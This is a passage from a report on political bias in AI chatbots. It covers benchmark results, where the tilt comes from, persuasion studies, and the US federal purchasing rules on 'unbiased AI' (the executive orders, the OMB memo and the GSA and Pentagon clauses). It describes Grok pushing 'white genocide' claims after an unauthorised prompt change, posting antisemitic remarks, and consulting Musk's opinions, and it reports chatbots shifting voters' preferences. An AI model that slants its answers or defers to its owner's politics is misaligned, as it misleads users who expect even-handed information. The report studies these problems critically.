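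OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is less reassuring than it sounds because the total includes responses on nonpolitical topics, such as recipes and spreadsheets, so it gives little indication of how often political answers are slanted.

### Tests of newer models

In May 2026, Phan, Kim and colleagues, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, reran Anthropic's test on newer models and added tests of their own. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, they asked models to praise and attack 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and had GPT-5.5 judge whether the framing matched. In one case GPT-5.5 itself declined to write a blanket attack on Islam and offered a narrower critique, but wrote a long attack on Christianity. Some pairs are debatable. "Empathy" and "logic"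 are not really opposing political causes, and a fair writer might well treat the streamer Hasan Piker and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes differently.

Phan and colleagues also made models choose between pairs of American policy proposals, then placed the models on a scale with politicians, where Biden is at −9.4 and Trump at +9.7. The positions are rough because the test forces a choice, which has the problems Röttger and colleagues identified, and because another AI model simulated the politicians' preferences.

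In June 2026, The Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and counted how many answers argued for only one side. The table combines the Post's results, as reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, with those of Phan and colleagues.

| Model | Even-handedness | Matching framing | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | Policy position |
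|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38% | 80% | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39% | 43% (Opus 4.8) | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 41% | 7% | none (mostly refused) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33% | 70% | not reported |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25% | 40% | +3.0 |

GPT-5.5's scores seem to conflict because they measure different things. The model will usually write for whichever side a user names, but when a user asks a question without naming a side, it tends to argue the left's case. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a high even-handedness score for a model whose answers lean well to the left when users don't name a side.

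The 80 percent figure is probably too high for everyday use. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a LessWrong forum reply to the Post, found that ChatGPT leaned only slightly left under more realistic conditions. It also found that Claude and Gemini carefully present both sides but often show some preference for centre-left views. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since these tests.

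### Where the tilt comes from

Vance's claim is about developers' beliefs, which a political tilt in a model's answers doesn't establish. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told Fox Business that they had not tried to assess the companies' motives. The tilt has at least four possible causes, which can operate together.

One possible explanation is the text that models learn from. Ceron and colleagues ran a left-right classifier over English training data and found mostly left-leaning political content, according to *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026). Consistent with this explanation, models also leaned left at two companies that don't fit Vance's description of secular American progressives. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", yet in the Post's test Arya gave left-leaning arguments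 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. The model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, leaned left nearly as often as OpenAI's. The lean could still have started with American developers if these companies trained their models on other chatbots' answers, as The Decoder suggests may have happened with Grok.

Post-training seems to add to the tilt. According to a summary by Phan and colleagues, Yujin Potter and colleagues found in 2024 that 18 models preferred Biden to Trump, and more strongly after post-training. The people who rate answers during post-training may pass on their own politics. But post-training also includes the company's instructions and safety training, so comparing models before and after it can't isolate the raters' influence.

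Some of the effect may be accidental. Suyash Fulay and colleagues found that training models to be truthful pushed them to the left. Safety training could have a similar effect. Developers teach models not to encourage hatred of minorities. In a mostly Christian country, a rule like that would plausibly protect Islam more than Christianity, which may be what happened with GPT-5.5.

The published evidence suggests that developers deliberately aim for neutrality. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* says that the company rewards the model for such traits and repeats the aim in its system prompts. Companies have an obvious interest in describing themselves this way. Even so, there is good evidence that training text and post-training influence a model's politics, and very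 little that the makers of the main text models set out to promote progressive politics. Their beliefs may still have an indirect effect, through the shared assumptions discussed earlier.

Developers can't put all the blame on the internet, though, because if they know about a tilt and can reduce it, leaving it in place is a choice, even if nobody put it there on purpose. With about 1,000 training prompts, Phan and colleagues raised a small open model, Qwen3-14B, from 82 to 98 percent on Anthropic's test. A system prompt was less effective. Adding Anthropic's own even-handedness instructions to Claude Opus 4.7 made its framing more balanced but its answers less helpful. The training method may not work as well on much larger models, and it relied on sample answers written by Gemini to define balance.

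### Grok and the exception for Musk

Grok is the clearest example of how a developer's instructions can change a chatbot's politics. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated topics. Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok, had often posted about the subject. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, telling it to give a particular answer on a political topic, and promised to publish Grok's system prompts.

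In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had left old instructions active for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI said the underlying model was not at fault. Later that month the company acknowledged that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up what Musk had said when users asked for its opinion, and it changed the instructions again.

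If xAI's explanations are right, neither the May nor the July incident was company policy, but both show how quickly a few lines of text can put an extreme view in front of millions of people. The searches for Musk's opinions are more telling because they show how an owner's views could reach users without anyone ordering it.

Tests of Grok's ordinary answers have produced conflicting results. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, raters saw xAI's models as the second most left-leaning. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that some evaluations place Grok among the left-leaning majority, while another found it the only right-leaning model of eight. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* compared seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

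In a study, Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. Grok made factual errors in nearly 52 percent of its answers about elections, compared with nearly 36 percent for the four chatbots combined.

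In the Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. On trans rights it took only the right's side, in line with Musk's public position. The Decoder thinks this suggests someone had intervened on that topic. Grok 4.3's even-handedness score of 53 percent is far below the 96 percent Anthropic measured for Grok 4, though the two teams may have set the models up differently.

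Vance is therefore right, in a narrow sense, to make an exception for Grok, since Grok 4.3 is less progressive than its main rivals. That doesn't mean Grok's users are less exposed to an owner's worldview. Grok has the best-documented cases of political instructions changing a chatbot's answers, and the latest version tested treated the two sides least equally.

### Whether slanted models change minds

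Potter and colleagues also had 935 American voters discuss the 2024 presidential candidates with a model over five exchanges. Nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. About 20 percent of Trump's supporters reduced their stated support for him, according to Phan and colleagues. Across all participants, Biden's lead over Trump grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. That would be a large effect for a campaign advertisement, but the voters reported their preferences right after the conversation, and such a change may well fade before election day.

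Jillian Fisher and colleagues deliberately made models liberal or conservative and tested their effect on 299 Democrats and Republicans. Participants tended to move towards the model's side even when it was not their own. This supports Vance's worry that a slanted chatbot can influence people.

Warning people that a model may be politically biased seems to help them resist its persuasion. In the experiment behind *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Republicans read that left-leaning sources may have skewed a model's training, and Democrats read the same about right-leaning sources. The warnings made the model less persuasive. Vance's speeches may have a similar effect on conservatives who hear them. The drawback is that people who distrust a chatbot will also resist it when it corrects a mistake.

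### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no model can be fully neutral. Every answer to a political question takes some position, if only through its wording and the views it includes. Refusing to answer can also favour one side, usually the one that supports the status quo. Training data and human raters add their own biases, and any standard for measuring neutrality is itself open to dispute. Fisher and colleagues therefore recommend ways to approximate neutrality, such as presenting several reasonable views, telling users about a model's leanings and encouraging a variety of models.

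The argument against perfect neutrality is convincing, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests, because people can still tell that some models are more balanced than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers to the Post, while GPT-5.5 argued only for the left in 80 percent. A company can't excuse a result like GPT-5.5's by pointing out that even Gemini's isn't perfect.

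Hall objects to making neutrality the goal in every case. He told Harrison that it is "not a panacea", because some matters of fact or principle should outweigh users' perception of slant. The Hitler question is one of those. On the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree, a model has much less reason to pick a side. For now, AI companies mostly decide which questions belong in which group. Hall writes in his essay *AI's Political Architecture* that this could produce either healthy competition between well-informed models or a media system under billionaires' control.

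## How the demand for unbiased AI became federal purchasing rules

The Trump administration has acted on the complaint about "woke AI" mainly through federal purchasing, which needs no new law from Congress. Like any customer, the government can tell an AI company how it wants political questions handled, and it is a very large customer.

### The orders of 2025

Trump signed the first order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), three days after returning to office. He told officials to find and undo agency actions under Joe Biden's 2023 AI order that hindered American AI dominance. In the order's one sentence on bias, he said the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He defined neither phrase and set no penalty, but he gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

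The Commerce Department's standards branch had already dropped "AI fairness" from its appeal to outside researchers and told them to work on "reducing ideological bias", The New York Sun reported. The House Judiciary Committee had also subpoenaed 15 technology companies about their earlier efforts to reduce harmful and biased outputs.

The AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, recommended that the government contract only with developers whose language models are objective and free of ideological bias imposed from above. It also recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The same day, Trump signed an executive order on federal purchasing of AI. He urged every American company to join the government in "rejecting poisonous Marxism", according to Axios' *Trump signs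 executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), is more restrained. It opens by citing the Gemini pictures, without naming Google, and a model that told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. But it also states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private marketplace. It requires the heads of federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The order binds vendors only through their contracts, so a company that sells nothing to the government has no duties under it.

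Vance's documented role in this is small. His Paris pledge came 19 days after the January order, so he was restating a policy that Trump had already signed. Trump asked his advisers on science, AI and national security for the Action Plan, and assigned the July order to the budget office and other agencies to carry out. Neither order gives the vice president a task. Vance may have pressed for the orders in private, but he is documented only as a prominent advocate of the policy.

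### What the two principles require

When a user asks for facts or analysis, the truth-seeking principle requires the model to be truthful, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

Ideological neutrality requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Its developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in its answers unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

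Because the second part uses the word "intentionally", a developer has probably not broken it if its model leans left because of the text it learned from and nobody aimed for that. The rule also makes an exception for visible judgments, and Trump told the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A company could apparently instruct its chatbot to argue from a conservative Christian or a socialist standpoint, publish the instruction and satisfy that part of the rule. This is closer to a ban on hidden slant than on all slant, and Vance had promised much more in Paris.

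### The budget office's memo

The July order gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to issue guidance explaining the principles to agencies. The office's director, Russell Vought (2025), issued it three weeks late, on 11 December, as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04). Vought repeated the principles but left out the words "such as DEI".

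Every request for bids on a language model must now ask the vendor for four things:

- the policy on acceptable uses;
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer trained and tested the product;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more information, perhaps because the public will use the chatbot, can ask about system prompts, content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the results of bias tests. Vought gave paired political prompts as an example of a bias test. He advised against demanding model weights. He also let agencies judge which principle matters more for a given tool. For one that summarises cybersecurity incidents, truth-seeking is likely to be more relevant than neutrality.

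If a model falls short, the vendor gets a chance to fix it, so one bad answer would not end a contract. If the vendor refuses, the agency can terminate the contract for default, and under the July order the vendor then pays for removing the system. Agencies should make the relevant terms "material", meaning important enough that a vendor that breaches them can lose its eligibility and payment.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the memo lapses after two years unless the office extends it. It does not cover national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it there. Agencies also do not have to apply it to models they obtain under a free open-source licence. For image generators, the kind of product that started the controversy, they need only use the guidance "where practicable".

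Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Vendors have a reason to choose flattering tests and could easily find some, because a model can do well on paired requests, as GPT-5.5 did, and still argue mostly for one side when users don't specify a side.

### From draft to contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies use, so its standard terms reach a large part of the federal market. On 6 March 2026 it published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which would require contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles. GSA kept the reference to DEI and the ban on intentional partisan judgments, but dropped the exception for judgments that users can see, which was the easiest way to comply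 with the presidential order.

The government could also test a system at any time for "unsolicited ideological content", using benchmarks it did not have to disclose. The law firm Baker Botts objected that the draft gave no standard for separating ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. It also warned that the government might treat companies' tests for demographic bias as ideological, even though state laws increasingly require them.

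GSA published a second draft on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found that it was more lenient than the first in most respects but stricter on bias. It required contractors to "ensure" compliance, whatever effort that took. It also replaced the reference to DEI with a list of ways ideology might enter a model, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

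More than 75 comments followed. Many objected that the duties fell on the wrong companies, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other firms' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no independent authority to impose it across the government. Nvidia worried that developers who publish open models, and may never see any government data, could not meet the clause's obligations, so the government would lose access to their models. Microsoft was also concerned about open and third-party models. A contractors' coalition wrote that firms like its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

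That last objection is hard to answer, because nobody knows how to build a perfectly neutral model and a reseller can't retrain one. Under a duty to "ensure" neutrality, contractors would have had to promise something that even the developers can't deliver.

GSA gave way on much of this. Its final text became public around 1 October and took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) noted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the term "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan judgments. The remaining duty is to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective on factual questions, and to have it acknowledge uncertainty.

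| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | "Ensure" that the model follows both | "Reasonable efforts" on factual accuracy and objectivity |
| Intentional partisan judgments | Banned | Banned, with a list of methods | Ban removed |
| Government's own bias tests | Allowed, with no duty to disclose them | Allowed, with disclosure only if used against the contractor | Allowed |
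| Suspending the model | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's share of removal costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

The final clause covers only AI that the government is buying, not tools that a contractor uses internally. If a material change makes a model's output more biased or less truthful, the contractor must report it within seven days. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a policy that stands until the agency rescinds it or replaces it with a formal rule. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, says GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of contracts on 6 November.

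Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" when the principles were removed. She said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually", according to Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. But GSA cannot repeal a presidential order. Agencies must still buy only models that follow both principles, and contractors must still hand over related documents and testing methods on request.

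On 20 October, the day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon's contracting chief, John Tenaglia, by contrast told acquisition leaders in a memo that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates: one for choosing what a vendor must disclose, one for requesting bids and one for the contract itself. Each part of the department can adapt them to the risk of a purchase. A company could therefore have an explicit duty of neutrality when it sells a model to the Army but not when it sells the same model through GSA.

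### Whether any vendor has lost a contract

A search of news coverage found no vendor that had lost a contract for violating the principles. This proves little so far, because the GSA clause is less than two months old and an agency that quietly chose a different bidder would not make the news.

Anthropic's exclusion from federal work in 2026 followed a dispute over permitted uses, not political slant. The government ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology after it and the Pentagon fell out over whether the military could use Claude for "all lawful purposes", as Burr & Forman explain in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

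### A chatbot and a tariff

Suppose the Commerce Department runs a chatbot for small businesses, and someone asks whether foreign countries pay American tariffs. Trump has often said that they do, while Democrats mostly say that Americans pay. Legally, the American importer pays the duty at the border. A foreign seller can absorb some of the cost by cutting its price, but economists who studied the 2018 tariffs found that American buyers bore nearly all of it. There were exceptions, such as foreign steelmakers, who later lowered their prices.

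To be truth-seeking, the chatbot must report this, including the exceptions and the fact that one set of tariffs can't show how every later one will work. Any uncertainty it reports must come from the evidence, so it can't invent a controversy just because politicians disagree.

Ideological neutrality, read carefully, requires the same thing. An accurate statement about who paid a tax is not a partisan judgment merely because one party likes it. The two principles conflict only if an official takes "neutral, nonpartisan" to mean that both parties' claims deserve equal space. The chatbot would then have to make the president's claim look stronger than it is. If the user then asks whether tariffs are good policy, the answer depends partly on how much someone values factory jobs or independence from China relative to lower prices. To be neutral, the chatbot should set out those considerations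 without choosing for the user.

GSA's final clause largely removes the formal conflict, because it keeps only the duty of accuracy. But the vendor's customer is still an administration with a stake in the answer. Officials can run their own tests for ideological content and suspend the model at any time, so a cautious vendor may prefer a vague answer about economists disagreeing. The same could happen to a Republican-sounding answer under a Democratic president. For example, a housing department that favoured rent control might object to a chatbot explaining that rent control in San Francisco led landlords to reduce the supply of rental housing.

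### The arguments over the rules

The case for the rules starts with a buyer's right to set requirements. An agency can require that a chatbot not lecture people who ask about their benefits, just as it can specify how fast a truck must go. Those people belong to both parties, pay for the system through their taxes and often can't get the service elsewhere. Agencies should also ask how a research tool handles contested evidence before buying it, and the disclosures in Vought's memo are mostly documents that developers already produce.

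Vagueness is the most common complaint. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but told Will that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Defenders can reply that contracts are full of words like "reasonable", and that paired prompts give neutrality a fairly concrete meaning. That reply works only if both sides can see the test, because otherwise a vendor can lose business over a benchmark it has never seen. GSA could fix much of the problem by publishing its benchmarks, or at least sample questions.

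The rules might also change the models that companies offer the public. Developers generally sell the government a version of the model that the public uses, and the July order concerns how a model is "developed", not only how it behaves on a government website. Trump's appeal to "all American companies" suggests that he would welcome this wider effect. A vendor can limit it by giving agencies a separate system prompt, though that is cruder than retraining. The June draft, which covered the choice of training data, would have made it much harder to keep the government and public versions separate. The final clause requires only reasonable efforts, so the pressure is now weaker.

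Critics also object that the government is choosing viewpoints. Brookings asked what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" would mean in practice. The order's partial answer is not neutral, since it lists the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism among the faults of DEI and names no dogma of the right. A model that explained the research on hiring discrimination could be faulted under that passage, even though truth-seeking would require the explanation. The passage is in the order's statement of purpose, not in its principles. Vought and the June draft both left DEI out, but Trump has not amended the order.

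Supreme Court precedent partly supports each side. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court let the government fund family planning services while forbidding the funded projects to counsel patients about abortion. By that reasoning, an agency can probably decide what its own chatbot tells the public. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a condition that forced groups receiving federal money to adopt the government's view as their own. A rule about how a company trains the model it sells to everyone looks more like that condition than like the restriction in *Rust*.

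Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thinks GSA's final wording leaves less room for "political weaponization" than the drafts did. But he thinks an official could still "force the hand of a vendor", because even a requirement to be objective depends on who interprets it.
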